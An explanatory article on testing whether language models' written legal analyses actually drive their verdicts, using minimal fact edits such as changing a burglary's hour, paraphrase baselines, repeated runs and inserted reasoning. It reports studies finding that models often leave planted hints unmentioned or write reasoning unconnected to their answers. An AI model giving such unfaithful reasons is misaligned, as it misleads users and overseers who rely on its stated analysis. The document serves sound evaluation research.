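# Changing the facts of a legal case to test whether a model's stated reasoning drives its verdict

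## What does it mean for a stated reason to drive a legal verdict?

A language model that decides a legal question usually produces a verdict and a written analysis supporting it. Researchers test whether the analysis is connected to how the model reached the verdict. They change one fact in a fact pattern (the short account of events to be judged) and give the model both versions. The verdict and the written reasons should both change if the law attaches a different result to the changed fact, and the verdict should stay the same if the law gives that fact no weight.

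Common-law burglary is a convenient example because its definition divides easily into parts, which lawyers call elements. In 1986, *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device*, by Rissland and Ashley, defined the elements of a civil claim as "generalized statements of what facts must be proven" for the claim to succeed, and the same idea applies to crimes. For burglary, the prosecutor must prove six elements: a breaking, an entry, a dwelling, an owner other than the accused, night-time, and intent to commit a felony. If any one of these is missing, there is no burglary, however incriminating the other facts are.

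Suppose Dana forces the green back door of her neighbour's house at 2 a.m., meaning to steal the jewellery upstairs. She has committed burglary. If she had entered at 2 p.m. instead, the burglary charge would fail, though she would probably have committed some other crime. If the door had been red, the verdict would be the same. The hour is a decisive fact (lawyers say "dispositive") because changing it changes the correct verdict under the governing rule, so we call that change a decisive edit. The colour of the door is an irrelevant detail, and changing it is a neutral edit.

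Both labels depend on the rule as much as on the story. Many modern burglary statutes have no night-time element, and under one of those, changing the time to 2 p.m. would be a neutral edit. The new time also needs to be clearly daytime. If it were dusk, competent lawyers might disagree about whether night had fallen, and the tester would have no agreed verdict to compare with the model's.

Law students learn to write up such a problem by giving the issue, rule, application and conclusion, in that order. For Dana, the issue is whether she committed burglary, and the rule is the definition above. The application takes the elements one at a time and ties each to a fact in the story, and the conclusion gives the verdict. A writer who says "the entry took place at 2 a.m., so it took place at night" is giving the hour as part of the reason to convict, and so accepts that the case for convicting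 would fail if the entry had taken place at 2 p.m.

### Changing the facts is an old legal method

Law teachers and judges used this technique long before anyone tried it on a machine. Rissland and Ashley describe how teachers vary hypotheticals to bring out assumptions that students have not noticed they are making. Judges do the same with advocates, as the US Supreme Court Justices did in *Lynch v. Donnelly* (1984), a case on whether a city could display a Christmas crèche. They asked whether the city could show a nativity scene without Santa Claus and the trees around it. They also asked about a crèche that was one barely visible ornament on a tree, and about three camels in the desert with a star overhead. Each question changes the display's size, its religious content, its likely viewer or the government's part in it, and the advocate's reply shows whether that feature matters under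 the rule he is defending.

The exchange in *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984) was harsher. The lawyer for the copyright owners argued that Sony was liable if it sold video recorders knowing that buyers would copy protected programmes. A Justice asked whether Xerox would also be liable if it knew that people were making illegal copies on its machines. "To be consistent, Your Honor, I'd have to say yes," the lawyer answered, and he later lost the case. His answer followed his stated rule, but led to a result that few people would accept. A model can fail in the opposite way, by stating an acceptable rule and then giving verdicts that do not follow it.

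To vary facts usefully, one has to know which ones are worth varying. HYPO, the program that Rissland and Ashley built for disputes over software trade secrets, chose them using about 30 "dimensions", each a cluster of facts that some court had treated as a reason for deciding a claim. One dimension covers secrets that the owner disclosed voluntarily. It depends mainly on how many outsiders learned the secret, and a lower number helps the plaintiff. Given a case, HYPO could add the missing fact that makes a dimension apply, make the case stronger or weaker on that dimension, or take it to an extreme.

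In its small library of precedents, one plaintiff lost after disclosing a secret to 100 people, and another won after disclosing to 6,000. The number of disclosures is clearly relevant, but a tester who changed 100 to 6,000 could not safely predict whether the verdict should change, because only a decisive fact supports that kind of prediction.

When the governing law comes from past judgments rather than a list of elements, it can be hard to tell which facts are decisive. The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart gave an influential answer in 1930. *Ratio Decidendi* (Lücke, 1989) describes his theory as holding that the binding part of a precedent consists of the facts the judge treated as material, plus the decision based on them. Goodhart's example was *Hambrook v Stokes*, in which a woman died of shock after seeing a carelessly caused car accident that threatened her child, and her husband recovered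 damages. For Goodhart, whether the claim would have succeeded for a mere bystander depended on how the judge had treated the fact of motherhood. If the judge had declared it immaterial, expressly or by implication, the bystander's estate could recover too.

Critics questioned what Goodhart meant by "facts". The snail in the ginger beer bottle in *Donoghue v Stevenson* can be read as that particular snail or as an example of a class of things, and the choice settles whether swapping it for a mouse would be a neutral edit. Lücke defends a modified version of Goodhart's theory against sceptics such as Julius Stone, who thought it an illusion that a single case stands for a single binding reason. The question remains open among judges. In the lecture *Precedent in English Law*, Leggatt (2024), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued that two approaches to precedent coexist in English law and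 that lawyers mostly muddle along with a mixture of them. The answer key for a test built on precedent therefore depends on a particular reading of that precedent. A test built on burglary avoids most of this problem because the offence has a short list of elements.

Ashley returned to the problem with language models in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. The paper represents each case as a set of factors, facts that tend to favour one side, and arranges them in a hierarchy under the broader legal concerns they support. A difference between a precedent and the current case is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent cannot play it down by pointing to another fact that serves the same purpose. The second condition matters when editing a case, because deleting a fact changes little if another fact serves the same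 purpose. The study gave six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 253 problems at each of three levels. The models were right between 64.82% and 92.09% of the time when asked whether a particular difference could be emphasised or played down, but only between 11.46% and 33.99% of the time when asked for all the significant differences. The marking was strict, because one missing or extra item made the whole answer wrong. However, the models were given the factors and the hierarchy, so a lack of legal knowledge cannot explain their errors.

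### A right answer with idle reasons

Suppose a model reads the 2 a.m. version of Dana's story and convicts her. It writes that she broke in by forcing the door, that she entered, that the house was her neighbour's dwelling, that 2 a.m. is night, and that she meant to steal. The verdict is correct, and the analysis is plausible, meaning that a competent reader would find it persuasive.

Neither fact shows whether the analysis is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the verdict. The model may have convicted because the story resembles the many burglary stories in its training data, with a forced door, hidden jewellery and a culprit who means to steal. In that case the sentence about the hour is true and legally apt but had no effect on the verdict, and the model would still convict if the entry were moved to 2 p.m.

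*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states the general principle that if one can replace an assertion in an argument with its negation and still get the same answer, the assertion was irrelevant to that answer. How much one unchanged verdict proves depends on the scoring and on how stable the model's verdicts are when only the wording changes.

An analysis can also be faithful when the verdict is wrong. For example, a model might wrongly state that common-law burglary has no night-time element and, for that reason, convict Dana of it at 2 p.m. For a supervising lawyer, this may well be a better failure than stated reasons that don't drive the verdict, because the mistake is visible in the written analysis. In the other case, the lawyer would find nothing to correct until the model decided a case in which the hour mattered.

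### What a chain of thought reveals about the answer

Many models write a chain of thought, step-by-step text that precedes the final answer. Because the answer comes after the steps, and the model has the steps in its input when it produces the answer, it is tempting to read them as the cause. (Where a model gives its verdict first and its analysis afterwards, the analysis cannot have caused the verdict, although it might still describe the cause accurately.)

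Two studies from 2023 showed that a model's stated reasoning does not always drive its answer. Turpin and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt that biased a model towards a particular option. The answers followed the bias, but the chains of thought gave other explanations and never mentioned it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes that result, then reports experiments that left the question unchanged and instead cut the chain of thought short or inserted a mistake before letting the model continue. The main model tested was an assistant with 175 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice tasks. The chain of thought changed its final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers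 of a smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, more often than those of the large one.

Lanham and colleagues could not observe the model's inner process independently, so they could look for particular kinds of unfaithfulness but could not certify a chain of thought as faithful. They also noted that reasoning written after a conclusion has become inevitable may still be accurate. They guessed that a model relies on its written steps when it cannot do the task without them. Later work is consistent with this. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it, and that it can otherwise be "performative", with the model writing on long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of the chain of thought to task difficulty. If this carries over to law, a strong model's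 written analysis is least likely to drive its verdict on easy problems, such as a textbook burglary.

Other researchers measured how often models acknowledge an influence on their answers. They usually plant a hint in the question, keep the cases in which the hint changes the answer, and count how often the chain of thought acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026) reports those figures in *Lie to Me* and ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A keyword count also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of the answer text, which is the part that someone asking for legal advice would normally read. These rates depend on how the cases are classified, and three methods applied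 to the same 10,276 cases gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also raise a good objection to the method, which is that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. They tested three small models, two from the Llama 3 family and Gemma 3 4B. Under the hint test, at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought counted as unfaithful. Under other tests, which check whether the answer depends on the written steps, many of those chains counted as faithful, in some models more than half. When the hint was a professor's opinion and Gemma had 16 attempts, it mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases. But the models rarely mentioned hints in metadata or visual marks, however many attempts they had, so incompleteness cannot be the whole explanation.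 The objection is also weaker for legal analysis, because a lawyer who applies burglary without addressing the night-time element has left out something that legal analysis requires.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested models on seven kinds of task, including legal questions. It inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of each model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model had to keep its reasoning and answer on the same side, or openly explain a switch, both with and without the inserted argument. The inserted argument also had to change the side taken by either the reasoning or the answer. Across 12 open models, including Qwen3 and gpt-oss, 49.7% of outputs failed. Outputs were faithful more often in law than in mathematics and code, which the paper links to the greater room for argument in legal questions.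 This is only slightly reassuring, because room for argument also makes it easier to write a coherent case for a side already chosen.

The same study found that accuracy was only weakly related to faithfulness after adjusting for differences between models and tasks, and the relationship was not statistically significant. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) used different measures and also found no consistent association. A high score on bar-exam questions is therefore poor evidence that the model's accompanying analyses are faithful.

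Unfaithful reasoning also appears when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that frontier models contradict themselves on paired questions. A model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and give reasoning that supports each answer. Asking about Dana at 2 a.m. and again at 2 p.m. creates the same kind of pair, except that the definition of burglary is what rules out convicting Dana both times.

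## How is a test built, and what does a changed verdict prove?

To find out whether the hour affects a model's verdict on Dana, a tester needs her story set at 2 a.m. and the same story set at 2 p.m. If the model convicts her in one and acquits her in the other, the hour may be the reason, but models also change their verdicts when only the wording changes, and sometimes when nothing changes. A good test therefore includes more than two versions, and the tester runs each one several times.

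### Building the versions

The tester starts with a case whose answer competent lawyers agree on. Dana's entry at 2 a.m. is such a case, as long as the prompt makes clear that the common-law definition of burglary applies.

The tester then picks a decisive fact. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a set of 8,000 altered criminal cases. The tester can choose from the kinds of fact they list, which include the conduct itself, the amount taken, the harm done, the accused's state of mind, exceptions such as self-defence, and facts that separate one offence from a similar one, such as theft from fraud. For Dana, the hour is convenient because the story can state it in two words.

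The edit should be the smallest one that leaves the story coherent. Replacing "2 a.m." with "2 p.m." changes a single letter, but if Dana carried a torch and the neighbour was asleep upstairs, the edit probably has to remove those details too. Otherwise some details suggest day and others night, and the model's verdict is hard to interpret.

Next, a lawyer who does not know the intended answer should decide the edited case. Suppose the tester tries to remove the breaking by having Dana open a closed but unlocked door instead of forcing it. At common law, opening a closed door is still a breaking, so the edit is neutral, though a lay editor might expect an acquittal. Some tests skip this check. *LexFlip* (2026), which tests measures meant to detect changes in legal meaning, replaces the French *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may") and assumes that the meaning has changed. That assumption is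 safe for these two words, but the paper acknowledges that a small expert study would be stronger.

The last two versions are a neutral edit, such as describing a door as red, and a paraphrase, which states the same facts in different words. The paraphrase shows how easily the verdict changes without a legal reason. The tester then gives each version to the model several times, in separate sessions, so that the model never sees its answer to one version while deciding another.

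### Editing by hand, by template or with a language model

Editing by hand is the best-established way to build such a test. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked the builders of ten language data sets, covering tasks such as film reviews and reading comprehension, to make small changes to their own test items, usually ones that altered the correct answer. The builders first listed the phenomena that their data set was meant to cover, then edited items to match. They did not look at a model's answers while editing, because an editor who does tends to choose changes that expose that particular model's weaknesses. Models of the time scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals. For many of the data sets, roughly 1,000 edited items took about a week of one person's work, though legal fact patterns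 would probably take longer.

Using a template is faster. The tester writes the story once with a gap for the hour or the name, and a program fills the gap. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that works this way. In its user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The weakness of templates is that they produce tests that are too alike. For example, the *LexFlip* paper points out that a developer could tune a system to its edits without giving the system any general sensitivity to law. Many of those edits also swap a word for its opposite or add a negation, and some of the tested systems had trained on examples of that form.

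A language model can write varied edits cheaply from a very short instruction. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) prompted models to reverse a paragraph's sentiment with as few edits as possible. But to move a case across a legal line, the model has to know where the line is. Gardner and colleagues argued more generally that automatic editing usually requires a model that can already do the task.

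The way the facts are edited can also affect the result. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared questions that language models had altered freely with questions altered under fixed linguistic rules, such as replacing "all" with "some". How useful a model's explanations appeared depended heavily on which set was used, and the rule-guided edits tended to give steadier results. For legal work, a sensible compromise is to let a model draft the edits and have lawyers decide every edited case, though this loses much of the labor saved by automation.

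### Scoring the verdicts

A flip is any difference between the verdicts on the original and the edited case. Whether a flip is good depends on the edit. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes CheckList's invariance tests, in which the answer should stay the same, and its directional tests, in which the answer should change in a stated way. Legal versions of these tests use three measures.

invariance = neutral pairs with the same verdict on both cases ÷ all neutral pairs

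correct-flip rate = decisive pairs with both verdicts correct ÷ decisive pairs with the original verdict correct

pair accuracy = pairs with both verdicts correct ÷ all pairs

For decisive edits, pair accuracy equals accuracy on the original cases multiplied by the correct-flip rate. A model that decides 90% of the originals correctly and correctly flips its verdict on half of those has a pair accuracy of 45%. Gardner and colleagues use a more general version, "contrast consistency", which requires a correct answer on every case in a group of any size.

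A flip after a decisive edit should count as a success only if the new verdict is correct for the edited facts. Chen and colleagues also say this, but their printed formula for "change alignment" counts every flip. By that formula, a model that acquits Dana at 2 a.m. and convicts her at 2 p.m. succeeds, although it is wrong both times. When more than two verdicts are available, a model can also move from a correct verdict to an incorrect one. If an edit turns a theft into a fraud, a model that moves from theft to robbery has responded to the edit but got the law wrong.

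The following example uses invented numbers for 100 pairs of cases. In each pair, the accused is guilty in the original and not guilty after a decisive edit, and no other verdict is possible.

| Invented model | Accuracy per case | Any flip | Correct-flip rate | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs on 15% of cases, independently | 85% | 74.5% | 85% | 72.25% |
| Always convicts | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
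| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always gives the wrong verdict | 0% | 100% | undefined | 0% |

The 72.25% is 0.85 × 0.85, which assumes that the model's errors are independent. If it always got both cases in a pair wrong together, its pair accuracy would be 85%; if it never got both wrong, it would be 70%. The model that always convicts is the best argument for scoring pairs. Its pair accuracy is zero because it never distinguishes a guilty Dana from an innocent one, whereas its 50% score on individual cases could be mistaken for a weak grasp of burglary. It would also have perfect invariance, because nothing changes its verdict. High invariance is therefore a good sign only when the correct-flip rate is also high.

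Gardner and colleagues say that tests of this kind have only negative predictive power. A wrong answer can reveal that a model puts the line between verdicts in the wrong place, but even a perfect score cannot confirm that the line is right everywhere, because nobody can test every case near it.

### Reading the verdict alongside the analysis

After a decisive edit, the model's verdict and its stated analysis may each change or stay the same. The table shows what a model might write about the 2 p.m. version if it convicted Dana in the 2 a.m. version, citing all six elements.

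| Verdict | Analysis | Example at 2 p.m. | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Moves | It was daytime, so the night-time element fails. Not guilty. | The verdict depends on the hour and the analysis reports this. The written reasons may or may not have produced the change. |
| Moves | Stays | She broke in at night, meaning to steal. Not guilty. | Something in the edit changed the verdict, and the analysis does not report it. |
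| Stays | Moves | It was daytime, so the night-time element fails. Guilty. | The model registered the change in writing, but the verdict did not follow. |
| Stays | Stays | She broke in at night, meaning to steal. Guilty. | The hour affected neither, so the original sentence about it was probably idle. |

Real answers are often less clear-cut. A model might list night-time as an element of burglary when the break-in happens at 2 a.m., then still convict when it happens at 2 p.m., explaining that burglary no longer requires night-time. The second answer is coherent under a modern statute, so only a reader who compares it with the first would notice that the model seems to have changed the legal rule to keep its verdict.

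An unchanged verdict must also be interpreted carefully. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used a test that inserts random adjectives into a question, and it treats an unchanged answer as no evidence about faithfulness. That is right for random adjectives, because nobody claimed that they mattered. A decisive edit is different if the original analysis made night-time a condition of guilt, because the model is then convicting in a case that its own reasons would exclude. But if the original analysis didn't mention night-time, an unchanged verdict is consistent with that analysis and is what we would expect.

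A neutral edit, such as changing the colour of the door, should change neither the verdict nor the substance of the analysis. If the verdict changes while the analysis still discusses the hour and the intent, the colour influenced the verdict in a way that the analysis omits.

### Scoring the analysis itself

The process that led to a model's answer is usually unknown, as Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) observe in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. Researchers therefore change the input and compare what happens to the answer with what the explanation says. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) ran a simple version of this test by inserting words into a question. If the answer changed but the new explanation did not mention the inserted words, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.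 They found this failure in between 37.04% and 59.04% of all items, depending on the model and data set.

It is better to mark the analysis element by element than to check only whether it mentions the changed fact, because an analysis may state that Dana entered "at 2 p.m." in its summary of the facts and then ignore the hour. For each of the six elements, the marker records whether the model found it present and which fact the model relied on. The marker then records whether the verdict follows from the findings taken together. After the change to 2 p.m., the finding on night-time should reverse and the other five should stay the same. If the model now finds that there was no breaking, it has changed a finding that the hour should not affect.

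Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a fuller method, which compares how much each part of a question influences the answer with how much the explanations imply that it does. An assistant model (GPT-4o) lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or vital signs, and then writes versions in which one concept has a different value or is missing. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version. The measured effect of a concept is the distance between the model's answers before and after the edit, which they calculate as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

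effect = sum over the possible answers of [new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)]

If a concept has several alternative values, its effect is the average over them. In an invented example, a model convicts Dana in 90% of runs when the hour in the case is 2 a.m. and in 20% when it is 2 p.m. The effect of the hour is 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.36. If painting the door red lowers the conviction rate from 90% to 88%, the effect of the colour is about 0.002.

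The implied effect is simpler. It is the share of explanations, across the original and edited questions, which indicate that the concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness is then the correlation, over all the concepts in a question, between measured and implied effects. A score near 1 means that the explanations cite the concepts that matter and leave out the ones that do not. (Because the estimates are noisy, Matton and colleagues fit a statistical model that pools information across questions.)

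They tried this on 30 questions meant to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. On the bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. With so few questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the ranking of the models means little. The individual cases are more informative. In one, a young woman collapsed at cheerleading practice, and the exam asked how to manage her condition long term. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept, yet Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

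None of these questions was legal, but the method would work on fact patterns if the tester included irrelevant details in the list of concepts. If the list contained only the six elements of burglary, each would have a large effect on a competent model's verdict, leaving little variation to correlate. Matton and colleagues also only removed medical facts and never replaced them, because it is hard to say what a slightly different test result should imply. Replacements are easier to interpret under settled legal rules, since a lawyer can say what a break-in at 2 p.m. implies.

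Another way to score an analysis is to see whether it helps a reader predict the model's next verdict. A lawyer would read the conviction in the 2 a.m. version of the case, with or without the analysis, and guess the same model's verdict in the 2 p.m. version. Hong and Roth ran this kind of experiment on general-knowledge questions, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B as the models to predict. When other language models did the guessing, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker guesser and 15 for a stronger one. Human guessers improved too. So explanations can help predict a model's behaviour even if they don't reliably describe how it reached a particular answer.

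All such scores deserve some suspicion because researchers rarely know the true reason for a model's answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created cases with a known reason by editing the facts a model had learned. One version of a model was edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both versions answer that Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons, so a good measure should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the version being tested. They tried seven measures, including a form of the inserted-word test, on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and all seven often failed to beat random guessing. Measures that gave a graded score did better than those that gave a yes or no, which is a reason to report how often an analysis cites the hour over many runs instead of judging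 one answer.

### Other explanations for a flip, or for its absence

An edit always changes more than the fact being tested. Replacing "he" with "she" throughout a medical history changes the patient's sex, but it also changes many words, and models are sensitive to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it did so 14.1% of the time. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, but without the paraphrase test, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

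Yang and colleagues' remedy is a paraphrase baseline, which measures how often the verdict flips when only the wording changes. The paraphrase has to alter about as much text as the edit does. With Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text rose from 5% to 60%, so comparing a light edit with a heavy paraphrase would make the edit appear to have no effect. They also re-examined a published study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Against the baseline, only 5 of 120 comparisons remained statistically significant, and none involved gender.

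A baseline this strict might hide real effects, so they tested it by swapping the patient's gender and asking the model whether the patient was male. The answer flipped 87% of the time for the 8B model and 96% for the 70B one, far above the baseline. The method also detected a small bias in Qwen3 32B, which was less likely to call someone a professor rather than a nurse when the biography described a woman. That bias changed the final answer less than 1% more often than a paraphrase did. It was visible mainly in the probabilities behind the answers, which developers of closed models often do not release. Low flip rates can therefore hide an influence that would matter in a closer case.

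The objection that wording, rather than the changed fact, caused the new verdict is weaker for a decisive legal edit than for a gender swap, because the tester has predicted which way the verdict will change and there is no reason to expect a paraphrase to favour acquittal. If changing "a.m." to "p.m." turns nearly every conviction into an acquittal, sensitivity to wording is a poor explanation. The paraphrase baseline matters more when the correct-flip rate is moderate, and it is essential for neutral edits, where the effects are usually small. A tester can also express the new hour in several ways ("mid-afternoon", "just after lunch") to check whether the effect persists. But paraphrases can change the legal facts. If "forced the door" becomes "went in through the door", the paraphrase may have removed the breaking, which would make the baseline too high.

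Verdicts can also vary when the facts haven't changed. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave three models the same 500 legal questions 20 times each, with identical text and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both possible verdicts at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The questions came from US federal appeals that had split the judges two to one, so verdicts in a clear case, such as a textbook burglary, should vary less. Still, if a model convicts in 14 of 20 runs, two single runs will give different verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and a tester who ran each version once could easily mistake this for an effect of the edit.

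Repeated runs deal with that problem. If the model convicts in 19 of 20 runs at 2 a.m. and 2 of 20 at 2 p.m., the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test still needs a paraphrase baseline, however. In the medical re-examination by Yang and colleagues, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the model's own random variation, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when the baseline was a paraphrase.

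The opposite error is to conclude from an unchanged verdict that the model ignores the changed fact. The verdict may be overdetermined, meaning that two or more independent grounds support it. Suppose Dana walks through an open door at 2 p.m. There was no breaking and it was not night, and either fact is enough to acquit her. Moving the entry to 2 a.m. should not change the verdict, but a tester who overlooked the open door would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the hour.

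It is safer to start with a case in which Dana is guilty, because removing any one element changes the correct verdict. Adding a missing element to an acquittal produces a conviction only if nothing else is missing. A more thorough test would use four versions, combining a forced or open door with 2 a.m. or 2 p.m., and only the forced door at 2 a.m. should produce a conviction. Matton and colleagues similarly suggest changing several concepts at once when their own method fails because concepts are correlated. The prompt should also ask a narrow question, because if it asks only whether Dana committed a crime, the answer is probably yes at either hour.

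Finally, lawyers may disagree about the correct verdict. *Caveat Lector* (2024) notes that some legal questions have several viable answers. A legal expert who read pairs of opposed answers from the study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found none of the analyses unsound. The answers differed because the models gave the arguments different weight from one run to the next. Drafting a rule in formal logic does not remove the problem. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine formal versions of ten provisions of EU law, all written by language models, and found that they gave different outcomes in some cases. Some of these differences matched controversies among legal commentators.

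The usual remedy is to have several lawyers decide both versions independently, then drop the pairs on which they disagree or report them separately. But the pairs they agree on tend to be easy and familiar, and a strong model needs its written reasoning least on easy problems. Results from these pairs may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles contested cases.

### Did the written reasons carry the change?

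Suppose a test avoids all of these problems. The model convicts Dana at 2 a.m. and acquits her at 2 p.m. in almost every run, paraphrases make no difference, and the analysis correctly gives the hour as the reason each time. The tester can then conclude that the verdict depends on the hour, but not that the sentence about the hour produced the verdict. The model may have settled on an acquittal as soon as it processed "2 p.m." and then written an analysis to match. Changing the story cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the new hour affects both the verdict and the analysis.

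To separate them, the tester has to leave the story alone and change the reasoning. Han and colleagues did this in RFEval when they inserted flawed arguments at the start of a model's reasoning. In Dana's case, the story would still say 2 a.m., but the model's analysis would begin by stating that she entered in broad daylight. If the model goes on to acquit her, the written text has power over the verdict. If it accepts the daylight, says that the night-time element fails and convicts her anyway, the text does not. (A tester can also swap the authority that the analysis cites, such as a statute or a precedent.)

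RFEval counts only cases in which the inserted argument opposes the position the model took without it, because an unchanged answer would reveal nothing if the argument supported that position. Its legal task has 1,082 multiple-choice questions. Across the 12 open models, 70.17% of the qualifying legal outputs were faithful, ranging from 39.58% for gpt-oss-120b to 91.04% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Across all seven tasks, the most common failure was incoherence after the insertion, meaning the model changed sides somewhere between the inserted argument and the final answer without explaining why.

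RFEval requires the insertion to change either the reasoning or the answer. It would therefore count a model as unfaithful for pointing out that the story says 2 a.m., rejecting the claim about daylight and convicting Dana as before, even though a supervising lawyer would want that response. A legal version of the test should record open corrections like this separately from cases in which the model silently ignores the claim inserted into its reasoning.

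Written reasoning is also harder to test in closed models. Han and colleagues could edit the reasoning of open models directly, but providers of closed models often use safeguards that make this difficult. When the researchers instead supplied the flawed argument in conversation, the models often treated it as something the user had said. For many commercial systems, a tester can therefore establish that the verdict depends on a fact, but has no equally direct way to find out whether the written reasons affected the verdict.

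## Does the verdict change when a decisive fact changes?

The verdict often changes, but models miss enough decisive edits that a correct verdict on the original case poorly predicts how they would decide the edited one. Much of the evidence comes from Chinese criminal law, where researchers have built two large sets of edited cases. The results depend heavily on what kind of fact changes.

### Editing the facts of Chinese criminal cases

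In the set of 8,000 pairs that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, a typical case is only about 135 Chinese characters long. The model lists the articles of the Chinese Criminal Law that apply to each suspect, rather than answering "guilty" or "not guilty". Specific provisions, such as Article 347 on drug trafficking, define particular offences, while general provisions, such as Article 67 on suspects who turn themselves in, apply across offences. An edit is decisive if it changes the correct list.

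The paper works through a real judgment about a man who took 1,000 yuan over WeChat and delivered 2 grams of methamphetamine. We can invent an edit of each kind for this case. If his conduct changes so that he keeps the drug for his own use, the article on trafficking no longer applies. If his mental state changes so that he delivers a sealed parcel without knowing what is inside, he lacks the intent that the article requires. An edit to exceptions and conditions might change whether he turned himself in, which determines whether Article 67 applies. An edit to the amount might change 2 grams to 20, which raises the sentence from at most three years to at least seven.

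The scoring can fail to catch a model that ignores the change in amount. Chen and colleagues reduce each answer to statute identifiers before marking it, and in their examples these are article numbers. Article 347 covers selling either 2 grams or 20, so a model could lose no marks for missing a difference of several years in prison.

Some pairs are also less simple than the burglary example, either because they are labelled as leaving the correct articles unchanged or because they combine several edits. In one bribery case, the edits add an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender, but the only recorded effect is that Article 67 now applies. A model can get this pair right by reacting only to the surrender. In a breakdown of 296 pairs, even edits that the researchers classed as "noise" changed the correct articles 55% of the time, presumably because other edits were made alongside them.

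GPT-5.2, without any added system, scored 0.72 overall, 0.74 on change alignment and 0.69 on statute correctness. The overall score measures how well the model's list of provisions matches the correct list after the edit, counting both general and specific provisions. Statute correctness requires the list to be exactly right after a decisive edit.

Change alignment is harder to interpret because the paper defines it in two ways. The printed formula counts every flip, but the appendix defines the measure as the average score on decisive edits, and Chen and colleagues state there that their results use the appendix definitions. If so, 0.74 measures how well the new lists matched the correct ones, not how often the model changed its answer. This definition doesn't explain why GPT-5.2, when the prompt included worked examples, scored very slightly higher on exact lists (0.7361) than on change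 alignment (0.7359), since an exact list should earn full marks on both. The two scores may cover different cases.

These figures are not correct-flip rates, because they can include cases where the model was wrong about the original. The 0.69 is still an upper limit on pair accuracy, since a model cannot get both versions right more often than it gets the edited one right. The overall score can also fail to show missed edits. For example, if the drug seller turns himself in, the correct list grows from Article 347 to Articles 347 and 67, but a model that ignores the surrender still gets Article 347, the specific provision, right and may get half the marks.

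Changing the prompt made little difference. Instructions to match the facts to each legal element raised statute correctness from 0.69 to 0.71, and worked examples raised it to 0.74. LexGuard, which uses a logic solver to check the model's findings, reached 0.77.

A separate test used groups of similar offences, such as theft and fraud, or robbery and extortion. When at least one article in the group applied, GPT-5.2 selected exactly the right ones in 58.57% of cases. Its main error was leaving out an article whose conditions the facts met, which happened in 39.39% of cases. It chose a wrong article from the group, such as fraud when the facts showed theft, in only 6.39%. The model could select nothing if it thought no article applied, which may have encouraged omissions.

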